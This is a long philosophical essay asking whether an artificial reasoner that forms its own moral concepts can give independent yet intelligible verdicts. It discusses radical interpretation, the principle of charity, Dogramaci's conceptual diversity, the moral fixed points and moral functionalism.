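# Can an artificial reasoner's moral verdicts be both independent of human morality and intelligible to humans?

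## The two demands and the argument that they conflict

People commonly check their moral opinions against other people's. A newer idea is to check them against an artificial reasoner, a computer system that forms its own moral judgments. Supporters of this idea make two demands of such a system. Its judgments should not come from humans, since it would then only repeat human opinion, and they should answer the questions that humans ask. There is an argument that no system can meet both demands. The argument belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and what they are about, and partly to the philosophy of language, because it depends on what it takes for two thinkers to mean the same thing by a word.

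In one thought experiment, an artificial reasoner has learned nothing from humans. It has had no access to their writing, their ratings of its answers, or their examples of good and bad conduct. It observes what creatures do and consistently sorts their acts using its own word, "vek". It has never met the English word "wrong". Some humans want to know whether it thinks eating animals is wrong, so they show it people slaughtering a pig and eating it. The reasoner marks the act as vek.

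Whether they now have an answer depends on what "vek" means. If it means *wrong*, the reasoner has condemned eating meat. If it means something like *impossible to undo*, the reasoner has said only that the pig's death is permanent, which is not a moral verdict.

### Why anyone wants a second witness

Eating animals is a good test because everyone's judgment about it is open to suspicion. Most people grew up eating meat. In the essay *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks uses the treatment of animals as an example of a horrific preference that people hold collectively. A system that aims to satisfy human preferences would try to satisfy this one too. Sparks thinks a system that learns to predict human moral judgments does no better, because it copies the judgments of imperfect people at one time and place and may keep moral thought from developing further.

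Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), makes the point about human judgment in general. Science and public argument correct individual biases by checking people against one another, but they cannot correct a bias that the whole species shares. Adding more humans for that purpose is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Radically different aliens would help most. Without them, Gudmunsen proposes using artificial systems that have a nature and values of their own, and thinks the most promising way to get such systems is to let them evolve. The vek reasoner is roughly what that proposal would produce if it succeeded completely.

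Probability theory gives the hope a more exact form. Let A be the claim that eating animals is wrong, E₁ the first witness's report that A, and E₂ the second witness's report that A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states the usual condition for the two reports to be independent:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

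Once we know whether A is true, the first report makes the second neither more nor less likely. Suppose the probability of A is initially 50%, and each witness reports A with probability 0.7 if A is true and 0.3 if it is false. One report raises the probability of A to 70%. A second, independent report raises it to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the second witness copied the first, the probability stays at 70%.

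But independence alone is not enough. The same entry reports a proof by Erik Olsson (2002) that if neither of two independent reports would raise the probability of A on its own, the two together do not raise it either. So the vek reasoner must also have at least a slight tendency to judge correctly what is wrong, and being cut off from humans does not give it one.

Philosophers dispute how much evidence a copied opinion provides. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student cheating in a logic exam who sees that Anna has answered not-p, while Beth and Chad have answered p. All three are about equally good at logic, so the answers favour p until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth. Most writers on disagreement conclude that Chad's answer then adds nothing to Beth's. Jennifer Lackey objects that this depends on how Chad copied. If he first checked Beth's working, or even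 just satisfied himself that she was reliable, his agreement is some evidence. *When experts disagree* (2006) also holds that dependent opinions can sometimes add weight. These objections limit the principle that copied opinions add nothing, but they leave the reason for wanting a witness who did not copy. Even on Lackey's view, a copyist who merely repeats an answer adds nothing, and other copyists add only what comes from their own thinking.

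### Why the verdict has to answer the question

The calculation above assumed that both witnesses reported that A. If the second witness is the vek reasoner, and "vek" does not mean *wrong*, then its report is about some other claim, and the probability of A stays what it was after the first report. The demand for intelligibility is that a verdict answer the question that was asked, in a concept that the asker has or can learn.

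A *concept* here is what a word expresses, and what a thinker must have to hold a given belief. Nobody can believe that the lake contains water without the concept *water*. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it is true of. Two different concepts can have the same extension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of *water* and *H2O*. Both apply to the same stuff, but people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone thought about hydrogen.

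Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, first published in 2008, describes verdicts that a reader can predict without taking them to be moral ones. The Pebblesorters care most about building "correct" heaps and scattering incorrect ones, but they cannot explain what makes a heap correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. A leader once proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and later generations scattered it. A war over heaps of 1957 ended when a philosopher exhibited a heap of 103 and a heap of 19 side by side. The story never gives the rule, but a reader soon sees that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles (91 is 7 times 13, and 1957 is 19 times 103). The reader can now predict the Pebblesorters' verdicts better than they can, and so knows which heaps their word "correct" applies to. It would still be odd to call a heap of eight "wrong" on their authority,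 or to think they had contributed anything to human ethics. In the same way, someone could learn to predict exactly which acts the artificial reasoner will call vek without learning whether it thinks any of them wrong.

Moral concepts also differ in how much they describe. *Good* and *wrong* are *thin* concepts, which evaluate an act or a person but describe little or nothing about them. *Courageous* and *selfish* are *thick*. Calling someone courageous both praises them and describes them as willing to face risk. An act can be bad without being selfish, because a selfish act must also put the agent ahead of other people. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, he thought that thick concepts guide action and that whether they apply depends on how the world is. He thought thin concepts only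 guide action, but philosophers who believe in objective moral facts reply that whether *wrong* applies also depends on the world, because the world includes those facts.

Many thick concepts also belong to a particular way of life. *Chaste* makes sense within a certain sexual morality, and a society without that morality may have no such concept. A reasoner with no human history would be unlikely to arrive at *chaste* by itself. It seems more likely to arrive at *wrong*, because that concept has so little content. The question about eating animals uses the thin concept, but people who argue about meat soon use thick ones, especially *cruel*.

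### The reasoner that already speaks the language

The artificial reasoners that people actually consult are language models, and their position is the opposite of the vek reasoner's. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers first train it on enormous quantities of mostly human writing. At each point, a training program compares the model's prediction with the word the writer used and adjusts the numbers to make that word more probable. The developers then train the model on sample conversations and on feedback. People or another model compare its answers, often against a list of written principles, and the program adjusts the numbers towards the kind of answer they preferred. A computer can often check the answer to a problem in mathematics or programming,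 but it cannot check the answer to a moral question in this way.

Human morality enters at both stages of training. As *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023) observes, social norms guide how people behave and what they write, so the text contains those norms before anyone rates an answer. The feedback adds the views of the raters, or of whoever wrote the principles.

Hardly anyone complains that AI models' moral verdicts are unintelligible. Scientific American describes a study in which students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times*, and found no significant difference in value. This shows how good the advice seemed to its readers, but leaves open where it came from. Checking whether several models agree wouldn't help much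 either. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) found a partly shared structure in different models' moral answers, warned against reading it as a universal moral faculty, and suggested that something the models have in common may account for it. If so, their agreement is more like Beth and Chad's than like that of two students at opposite ends of the hall.

### The argument

The vek reasoner seems to be independent and unintelligible, and the language model intelligible and dependent. The dilemma generalises from the pair:

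1. To answer a moral question, a reasoner must have the moral concepts in which the question is put.
2. Any reasoner either has those concepts or lacks them.
3. If it lacks them, it gives no answer to the question.
4. If it has them, it has human moral content.
5. A reasoner with human moral content is not independent of human morality.

Therefore no reasoner can give an answer to a human moral question that is also independent of human morality.

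Premise 3 is premise 1 in reverse, so either both are true or both are false. Both rest on the idea that two people disagree about whether an act is wrong only if they use the same concept of wrongness; otherwise they are talking past each other. The vek reasoner illustrates this idea, but there is an old doubt about such cases. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson argued that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. If he was right, humans could never establish that the vek reasoner's concepts were entirely alien. The next section tests premises 1 and 3 using the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should, within limits, take a speaker's beliefs to be true or rational. The last of the four attempts at a middle way also tests them. It proposes letting a reasoner form its concepts separately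 and translating them afterwards, so a reasoner might lack the human concept and still say something that a translator could turn into an answer.

Premise 2 is nearly a matter of logic for any single concept, but a reasoner could have a thin concept such as *wrong* and lack a thick one such as *cruel*. Two of the proposed middle ways start from this possibility. In one, the reasoner shares only thin concepts with humans, and in the other, it derives thick judgments from thin concepts. Both test premise 4, since they try to minimize what comes along with the shared concepts.

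What premise 4 claims depends on what "human moral content" includes. If it includes only the concept itself, the premise is trivially true, since a reasoner that shares a human concept has that concept. But it may also include beliefs, because having a moral concept may require holding some of them. Someone who sees nothing wrong with torturing people for fun may not mean *wrong* by "wrong", and some philosophers hold that certain substantive moral propositions, the "moral fixed points", are true by virtue of the moral concepts alone. A separate section covers which moral beliefs come with a moral concept. Another applies premise 4 to existing systems and considers whether a language model could learn the moral words without also learning human verdicts.

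That leaves premise 5, where "independent" can mean two things. A reasoner has *conceptual independence* if it formed its moral concepts without taking them from humans. It has *verdict independence* on a particular question if human opinion on that question did not settle its answer. The vek reasoner has both. A child who grows up among meat-eaters learns the word "wrong" from them, so she lacks conceptual independence. But she may still come to think that eating meat is wrong, against the opinion of everyone who taught her the word. Premise 4 mainly concerns conceptual independence. The person who wants a second witness cares about verdict independence, because a witness who copies a verdict is worthless. Premise 5 moves from conceptual independence to verdict independence.

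Outside ethics the step often fails. Anna, Beth and Chad all have the same concepts of logic, but only Chad's answer depends on anyone else's. Barnett's second example fits this less well. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people tell it by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions count for no more than one of them would. None of the millions copied a verdict about this chicken, but they share a method, so anyone who has heard one verdict can predict the rest. On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another when the first can be predicted with certainty from the second.

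Dawn shares the concept *female* with all those people, but her verdict is independent of theirs because she doesn't share the method that links their verdicts to one another. If learning *wrong* is like learning *female*, a reasoner could take the concept from humans and still reach an independent verdict about eating animals. If learning it means picking up the human way of applying it, the reasoner's verdict would not be independent, even if no human ever told it anything about meat. The proposal to fix the subject by agreed cases while leaving the disputed ones open directly tests this step, and it works only if the first possibility is close enough to the truth.

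## Why a reasoner without our concepts cannot answer our questions

No dictionary translates "vek", and nobody speaks both the reasoner's language and a human one. To find out whether the reasoner has the concept of moral wrongness, humans would have to work out what "vek" means from the reasoner's behaviour alone. Philosophers have studied this kind of task since the middle of the twentieth century, and their work is the main support for premise 3, that a reasoner lacking our moral concepts gives no answer to our moral questions.

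### Interpretation from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language no outsider has ever learned, a task he called *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that he means something like "There's a rabbit", and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" in other situations and seeing whether people agree. Even if they agree whenever a rabbit is present and at no other time, the guess could be wrong, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts joined together, and the word might apply to those. Quine concluded that several incompatible translations could fit everything the people are disposed to say.

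The test also assumes that people who agree to "Gavagai?" have seen the rabbit and judged it correctly. If they were as likely to be wrong about rabbits as right, the linguist could learn nothing from their answers. Quine therefore advised translators to suspect the translation first when they find people asserting something absurd. This advice is called the "principle of charity", a slightly older term. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) reports that Neil Wilson introduced the term in 1959 for a rule about names: a name stands for whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. If Charles says that Napoleon ruled France, lost at Waterloo and came from Egypt, he is still talking about the man from Corsica, because two of the three statements are true of that man.

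Donald Davidson turned the rule into a general theory, which he called *radical interpretation*. What a speaker says depends on both what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes, and an interpreter knows neither. A man who looks at a hedgehog and says "rabbit" may mean *rabbit* and be mistaken, or mean *hedgehog* and be right. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, describes this interdependence of meaning and belief as the problem that a theory of interpretation has to solve. Davidson's solution was for the interpreter to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, and to work out the meanings on that assumption.

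Once the interpreter has worked out many of the speaker's meanings, they can go back and find the speaker's mistakes. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig, 2020) illustrates this with the hedgehog. If reading the man's "rabbit" as *rabbit* has worked on every earlier occasion, the smallest change to the interpreter's theory is to suppose that he misidentified this animal, especially if he couldn't see its head from where he stood. Charity therefore allows for error, but an interpreter who assumed nothing about how often the speaker was right could never ascribe any belief to him, even a mistaken one.

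In later work Davidson made the bolder claim that a creature that has never communicated with anyone has no definite thoughts. If this were true, the vek reasoner's marks would have meant nothing before it met its first interpreter, and the example would fail. Davidson's argument is that a viewer's remark about a television programme has many causes, including the light in front of the screen, the screen itself, the cable, the broadcasting station and ultimately the Big Bang, so something must make the remark about one of these and not the others. He answered that two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, and that they are talking about the point where the two lines of causes meet. He called this *triangulation*. Ludwig is not convinced. Two viewers on one sofa share the light, the screen and the cable as causes of what they say, so a second viewer doesn't single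 out any of them. A solitary thinker can also compare her own responses to a table by looking at it, walking round it and touching it. The case for premise 3 needs only charity, not Davidson's bolder claim.

### Translating "vek"

Suppose a translator watches the reasoner sort ten acts. She compares its sorting with which acts most English speakers would call wrong and which they would call wasteful.

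| Act | Vek? | Wrong? | Wasteful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning a full granary to spite a neighbour | yes | yes | yes |
| Draining a village's only well for a bet | yes | yes | yes |
| Boiling a full kettle for one cup of tea | yes | no | yes |
| Printing an email to read it once | yes | no | yes |
| Forgetting to switch off a lamp overnight | yes | no | yes |
| Torturing a prisoner for fun | no | yes | no |
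| Reading a friend's diary in secret | no | yes | no |
| Lying to a friend for money | no | yes | no |
| Mending a torn coat | no | no | no |
| Throwing out an old tin of soup that is still good | no | no | yes |

"Vek" matches "wrong" on four of the ten acts and "wasteful" on nine. If the translator chooses *wrong*, the reasoner has a horrifying morality that condemns overfilling a kettle but not torture. The principle of charity favors *wasteful*, which leaves the reasoner with only one mistake, about soup that it perhaps thought was spoiled. The six moral disagreements then disappear, although the reasoner's marks are the same under both translations.

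She can now read the reasoner's verdict on the slaughtered pig, which is that killing and eating it was wasteful. Many farmers would agree, since a pig eats more food than its meat supplies, but would still see nothing wrong with eating pork. So people who wanted to know whether eating animals is wrong have learned nothing about that from the reasoner.

But a translator can't rely only on counting matches. The translation *wasteful, unless the thing wasted is soup* matches all ten acts. If the translation with the most matches were always best, a translator could add an exception for every apparent mistake, and no speaker would ever count as wrong. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters show one way to prevent this. While they still accepted heaps of 91, *prime, or equal to 91* would have fitted their word "correct" better than *prime*. But later generations rejected those heaps. A good translation allows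 for errors that speakers themselves later recognise, so it has to treat 91 as an error.

### From trees to morals

Davidson argues that there is a limit to how much people can disagree about any subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains his argument with trees. Suppose members of another society seem to disagree with us about trees in more and more ways. At some point it becomes more likely that we have mistranslated their word as "tree" than that they believe all those falsehoods about trees. People can disagree about a few things concerning trees only if they agree about trees in most respects.

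David Cooper applied the argument to morality in 1978. He argued that we can identify someone's beliefs as moral beliefs only against a background of wide agreement with our own. Without that agreement, we have no grounds for calling the person's views moral at all, and so no grounds for calling them strange moral views. The table gives a small example. A translator who insisted that "vek" meant *wrong* would have to justify that translation when the reasoner applies the word to kettles but not to torture.

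One objection is that moral words may be less like "tree" than like "amusing", a comparison made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If another society laughed at almost nothing that we laugh at, we wouldn't suspect that we had mistranslated its word for "amusing", because we could recognise the word by the laughter. If "wrong" is tied to a human reaction in the same way, an interpreter could identify the word by that reaction and then discover a great deal of moral disagreement.

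Davidson rejected the comparison and thought that charity covered evaluations as well as factual beliefs. In an essay that Malpas quotes, he wrote that interpreting evaluative judgments rests on the same foundation as interpreting other attitudes, which is common ground. His reason was that to explain what people do, an interpreter has to work out their desires along with their beliefs and what their words mean. Someone who walks to the fridge, for example, may want milk and believe it is there, or may want to check the light. Myers (2004), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, points out that Davidson thought a principle of charity must govern desires too, and that this seems to commit him to an argument against scepticism about objective values, modelled on his argument against scepticism about the external world. In a later book with Claudine Verheggen, Myers develops such an argument and concludes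 that we share objective values.

Ludwig doubts that Davidson held the view of desire that Myers needs, on which people's desires as a whole respond to their beliefs about what is worth wanting. He thinks Davidson more probably accepted a sophisticated version of Hume's view, on which desires need not follow such beliefs. This matters for the vek reasoner because, if desires can vary freely, an interpreter can make sense of a creature that is right about nearly everything in the world but wants different things from us. Charity about facts would then give little reason to expect agreement about values.

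In "Moral Arguments" (1958), Philippa Foot argued for a similar limit by comparing moral words with "rude". Conduct is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who admits that a remark did exactly that, and still sees no reason to call it rude, hasn't understood the word. As Dogramaci summarises her argument, an outsider who resists drawing evaluative conclusions from facts as we would doesn't grasp our evaluative concepts. So if the reasoner knows that the prisoner is in agony for somebody's amusement, and doesn't see this as a reason to call the act vek, that is strong evidence that "vek" doesn't mean *wrong*.

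Foot also thought that not just anything could be a virtue, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for this claim. If courage means facing some difficulty for the sake of a perceived good, nearly everyone values it, but a warrior and a pacifist will call very different people courageous. If courage means facing death in battle, they can agree about who has it, but the pacifist won't value it. In both cases they share a concept and still have a serious moral disagreement, so Foot's criteria can rule out a morality about kettles without settling disagreements about war.

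### Communities that never disagree

So far charity has been advice to interpreters, who could follow it and still mistranslate a speaker who disagrees with us, without our noticing. Dogramaci considers a stronger principle, Truth-Max, on which the correct assignment of contents to a creature's beliefs is, within certain constraints, the one that makes the most of them true. This is a claim about content determination, or what makes a word express one concept and not another. If Truth-Max holds and "vek" fits *wasteful*, then "vek" means *wasteful*, and there is no hidden moral disagreement for a better translator to discover.

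Philosophers differ about the constraints. In Quine's version, a person's beliefs about their immediate surroundings tend to be true, while in Richard Boyd's, the beliefs that tend to be true are about whatever the person's words are causally connected with. Large errors are still possible. If a kidnapper moved someone's brain into a vat overnight, that person would wake up with mostly false beliefs about their surroundings, though the beliefs would come to fit the new environment in time.

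Dogramaci argues against what he calls the moral lottery. According to this argument, if *n* groups all disagree about morality and nothing marks one of them as the expert, each has at best a 1-in-*n* chance of being right. Sharon Street strengthens the argument by counting all the moralities that evolution could have given us, including ones that praise infanticide or value plants above people. Dogramaci replies that the argument works only if all these groups use the same concepts. If one group says that torture is wrong₁ and another, using a different concept, denies that it is wrong₂, they haven't contradicted each other.

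Dogramaci therefore proposes what he calls *conceptual diversity*. Each moral community has its own moral concepts, which are true of the things to which the community typically applies them. When an Aztec says it is permissible to cut out a sacrificial victim's heart, and an ancient Egyptian insists that the heart must stay in the body, they use different concepts of permission and can both be right. Dogramaci compares this with food. The Aztecs had true beliefs about avocados and the Egyptians had true beliefs about olives, but neither had any about the other's food, and nobody considers this a disagreement.

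Street and Gilbert Harman also want to interpret people's moral beliefs in a way that makes them true, but both conclude that morality is relative. Harman compares moral judgments to judgments about simultaneity. People thought that two events were either simultaneous or not, until Einstein showed that simultaneity also depends on a frame of reference. Harman thinks it would be mean-spirited to call every earlier judgment false, so he takes those judgments to have been about simultaneity relative to a frame all along, and he treats moral judgments the same way. Street argues that nobody can avoid deciding what there is reason to do, so nobody can regard their own views about reasons as hopelessly unreliable. Since evolution could so easily have produced other views, she concludes that a person's reasons must depend on that person's own attitudes.

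The difference between relativism and conceptual diversity lies in where the moral framework goes. Take the claim that *x* is a reason for *y* to do *z*, and let *m* be a moral framework:

Ordinary view: R(*x*, *y*, *z*)

Relativism: R(*x*, *y*, *z*, *m*)

Conceptual diversity: Rₘ(*x*, *y*, *z*)

For the relativist, a moral claim is partly about *m*, so changing *m* can change whether the claim is true. Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula, the cruel Roman emperor, would have no reason to stop torturing people. On Dogramaci's view, *m* only settles which concept a community is using. "Snow is white" depends on English for its meaning, but it is about snow. In the same way, "Caligula has a reason to stop" is about Caligula and his victims, and it stays true whatever his attitudes are. A critic may object that our concepts are as much a matter of luck as our attitudes, since we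 could easily have ended up with concepts for praising people who scream at purple things. Dogramaci thinks that anyone who asks which concepts are the right ones is already using the concept *right*, and he sees no further question to answer.

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* applies a similar thought to machines. Its Pebblesorters are about to build an artificial intelligence. Most of them are sure that a mind the size of a planet would see that a heap of eight is incorrect. The Heap Relativists fear that it might decide that heaps of eight are correct, and they want bombs strapped to the computers. Both groups assume that the machine would have views about correctness. But on Dogramaci's account, if it formed its own concepts and built heaps of eight for its own purposes, it would have no opinion about *correct* heaps. The Pebblesorters would learn nothing from it about which heaps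 are correct, although they might still need the bombs to protect themselves.

Dogramaci's view avoids making the truth of our moral beliefs a matter of luck, but it also makes it harder to learn about morality from an alien reasoner. The further the reasoner's verdicts are from ours, the less likely they are to contradict ours. People within a community can still disagree, because they defer to the community for the meanings of their words. Dogramaci says that a racist congressman, for example, can't easily use a concept that makes him right. The vek reasoner defers to nobody, so its word "vek" is true of whatever it regularly applies the word to.

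People want an independent check on human morality because they fear a bias that the whole species shares. But if a concept is true of what a community typically applies it to, there is little room for such a bias. People could be wrong about meat only if that judgment were an exception, at odds with most of what they say about suffering and killing. Dogramaci's argument also depends on Truth-Max, a principle he finds attractive but doesn't claim to prove. Other philosophers prefer a version of charity that makes speakers as rational as possible instead of as right as possible. Many also find it obvious that two such communities do disagree, and the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment was designed to bring out this intuition.

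### What agreement is worth when the translator chose it

A charitable translator picks whichever translation yields the most agreement. She shouldn't then be impressed by how much agreement she finds.

Suppose that the reasoner's marks have nothing to do with any human concept. The translator has 20 unrelated English words to try, and on each of the ten acts each word matches "vek" with probability ½, like a coin flip. A given word can match on eight acts in 45 ways, on nine in 10 ways and on all ten in 1 way. Its chance of matching on at least eight is therefore 56/1024, or about 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 words does so is

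1 − (1 − 56/1024)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

So when there is no real agreement, she will still, about two times in three, find a word on which the reasoner and English speakers seem to agree. A score of nine, like the one for "wasteful" in the table, is harder to reach by chance, but at least one of the 20 words will still reach it about 19% of the time.

The calculation is the same if the reasoner sorts acts with 20 words of its own and the translator looks for the one that means *wrong*. This is the case that matters to someone who wants an independent check on human moral judgment. They might trust the reasoner on an unclear moral case after hearing that it agrees with humans on eight out of ten clear ones. Suppose they are initially 50% confident that the translator has found its word for *wrong*, and that the true word would certainly match at least eight times. The match should raise their confidence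 to about 95% if the translator named the word before looking at the ten acts, but only to about 60% if she chose the best of the 20 afterwards.

Unlike coin flips, words such as "cruel" and "harmful" overlap, so 20 candidates give a translator fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky match. If she may add exceptions, she has far more. She can guard against lucky matches by choosing a translation and then testing it, unchanged, on ten acts she hasn't used. A word that matched by luck has only a 5.5% chance of matching on eight or more of those.

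### How much has to be shared

Davidson's general argument requires agreement on most matters, and most matters aren't moral. The vek reasoner could agree with us about trees, weather, pigs and knives, which would let a translator learn its words for them and find out whether it knows that pigs feel pain. This would help her, because some apparent moral disagreements are factual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about how to treat one another may disagree only about the soul. But no number of shared beliefs about pigs will show that "vek" means *wrong* and not *wasteful*, because a creature with either concept could hold all of them. Something has to connect the word with wrongness. If verdicts on acts do this, the shared beliefs must include moral ones, as Cooper thought. The other candidate is what the reasoner does with its verdicts, such as whether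 it blames anyone.

Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, questions whether shared beliefs of any kind are enough. He draws on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that people come to understand a foreign culture by picking up its skills and habits through long everyday contact, and that much of what they pick up is not belief. On this account, a table of ten acts is a poor way to learn "vek", and humans might do better to live alongside the reasoner until they could use the word themselves. They would then have a new concept, and might find it worth having. Jeffrey Stout, whose book Quirk discusses, thinks people often expand their moral vocabulary by adopting another group's terms. But the original question was whether eating animals is wrong, and a verdict in the new vocabulary would still not answer it.

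Nobody has worked out how much moral disagreement charity allows. Malpas says that Davidson's constraints work at a broad level and yield no substantive moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that they might secure agreement only on very basic evaluations, and Quirk gives an example of how little such agreement can settle. Two people accept that one may not do evil to promote good. One condemns a terrorist attack on supporters of an unjust regime, and the other answers that killing people who passively support tyranny isn't evil. An interpreter would credit them with the same principle, but they would still disagree about whether such attacks are wrong.

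Charity therefore rules out a reasoner that shares our concept of wrongness and rejects most of our moral verdicts, but it allows one that rejects a few. Suppose the table had instead shown that the reasoner applied "vek" to the torture, the diary and the lie but not to the kettle, and that it kept matching our use of "wrong" on acts the translator hadn't tried before. If it then applied "vek" to the pig too, she would have good reason to translate "vek" as *wrong*, and so to conclude that the reasoner thinks eating animals is wrong.

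The principle of charity doesn't require the reasoner to have learned its word from humans. Premise 3 is about what follows if a reasoner lacks our concept, and it seems to be true of the reasoner in the table. But it doesn't show that every reasoner without human teachers will lack the concept. To have it, such a reasoner would have to reach by itself most of the moral verdicts that humans already share, and charity gives no reason to expect that it would.

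## Which moral beliefs come with a moral concept

Charity doesn't determine which of our moral verdicts a reasoner with our concept of wrongness has to share. Some philosophers go further and hold that particular moral beliefs come with the concept. Premise 4 of the dilemma, that a reasoner with our moral concepts has human moral content, depends on whether they are right and on how many such beliefs there are.

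### The moral fixed points

In 2014 Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau proposed that a number of substantive moral propositions are conceptual truths. They called these propositions the *moral fixed points*. Three of their examples are, in slightly simpler words:

- It is wrong to slaughter another person for recreation.
- It is wrong to impose severe burdens on people simply because of how they look.
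- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.

"Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong. There is a moral objection to the act, though something else might outweigh it.

On this account, a conceptual truth is true because of the nature of the concepts in it. The concept *wrong*, by its nature, applies to every case of recreational slaughter. The proposition that recreational slaughter is wrong isn't empty like "bachelors are unmarried men", because many other acts are wrong too, so the two concepts are different. A conceptual truth also doesn't have to be obvious. It may well be a conceptual truth that knowledge takes more than justified true belief, but few philosophers saw this before 1963. For example, someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief, and good grounds for it, but doesn't know what time it is.

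Cuneo and Shafer-Landau list four marks of a conceptual truth. Kyriacou, in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, illustrates them with the claim that whatever is actual is possible. The claim is necessary, meaning it could not have been false. It is a priori, meaning people can know it by thinking alone. Denying it bewilders competent speakers, who would be puzzled by someone who agreed that surgeons transplant hearts but doubted that heart transplants are possible. And it has *framework status*, meaning it helps set the limits of its subject. The claim about recreational slaughter seems to have all four marks. It seems to have framework status because a code of conduct that had no objection to killing people for fun would hardly count as a morality. The marks are evidence of a conceptual truth but don't prove it, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that some of their examples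 may not belong on the list.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also use the fixed points against Street's version of the moral lottery. If every moral system for creatures like us has to include the fixed points, many of the systems she counts as moralities are not moral systems.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call someone who understands the words but still denies a fixed point *conceptually deficient*, a phrase they use broadly. The person may lack the concept *wrong* or grasp it poorly. The person may be confused about it, like a conqueror who thinks that nothing done to a defeated enemy can be wrong. Or the person may have the concept but fail to acknowledge something it plainly implies. So even on this view, a reasoner could have our concept of wrongness and reject a fixed point, but it would be making a mistake that a better reasoner with the same concept would not make.

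The word "human" in premise 4 also looks doubtful on this view. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau take concepts to be abstract things that exist whether or not anybody uses them. Any reasoner with the concept *prime number* is committed to 7 being prime, and that commitment doesn't come from human mathematicians. If *wrong* works the same way, a reasoner that reached the concept without human help would be committed to the same fixed points as we are.

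### Beings like us

The fixed points hold only for "beings like us, in worlds similar to our own". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have in mind beings who are mortal and embodied, feel pleasure and pain, can form friendships, and have some empathy. The world must have stable laws of nature, and people can't pop in and out of existence. The restriction is needed because if the dead always woke up unharmed the next morning, killing one another for sport might be no worse than a harmless game.

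An artificial reasoner might have no body, feel no pain, and survive deletion because somebody kept a copy. The fixed points still apply to its judgments about humans, because they are restricted by which beings a morality applies to, not by who makes the judgment. When the reasoner considers one human slaughtering another for fun, it is judging beings like us. But the fixed points don't constrain its judgments about its own kind, so they wouldn't imply that it was wrong for such reasoners to routinely delete and restore one another.

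The restriction also invites the objection that *wrong* is a thin concept, so its nature could not include anything about creatures with human bodies and psychology. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer with a distinction they take from the philosopher Kit Fine. The set whose only member is Socrates contains him by its nature, and Socrates is human by his nature. It follows that the set contains a human, although its own nature directly involves only Socrates. In the same way, the concept *wrong* might include nothing directly about humans but still yield a verdict on slaughtering them when a thinker combines it with other concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau only sketch this reply. If it succeeds, the reasoner needs to know what humans are like to see that the fixed points follow, but it could learn this by observing humans, without consulting their moral opinions.

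None of the examples on the list settles whether eating animals is wrong. The one about recreational slaughter concerns fellow persons. Another is that it is wrong to satisfy a mild desire if this requires killing many innocent people. Many vegetarians would accept that sentence with "animals" in place of "people", and much of the argument about meat is over whether that substitution is legitimate.

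### Defining moral words by their place in a network

In *Moral Functionalism*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit tie moral concepts to a much larger body of belief. They base their account on a theory about words for mental states. Under that theory, "pain" means whatever state plays the role that everyday psychology gives to pain: injuries cause it, and it makes people wince and seek relief. They argue that moral words work the same way, so an act is right if it has the property that plays the role of rightness in *folk morality*, the network of moral opinions that ordinary people share.

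To turn this into a definition, Jackson starts by collecting commonplaces of folk morality. Here are three:

1. Breaking a promise just for convenience is wrong.
2. A person who knowingly does something wrong is blameworthy.
3. A virtuous person is inclined not to do what is wrong.

He then replaces each moral word with a variable, using the same variable wherever the same word occurs:

1. Breaking a promise just for convenience is X.
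2. A person who knowingly does something X is Y.
3. A Z person is inclined not to do what is X.

Let M(X, Y, Z) be the three statements joined together. The definition of "wrong" is then:

An act is wrong if and only if it has X, where X, Y and Z are the only properties for which M(X, Y, Z) is true.

"Blameworthy" and "virtuous" are defined in the same way, using Y and Z. The commonplaces explain each moral word using the others, but the definitions aren't circular, because they define all three words at once and contain none of them.

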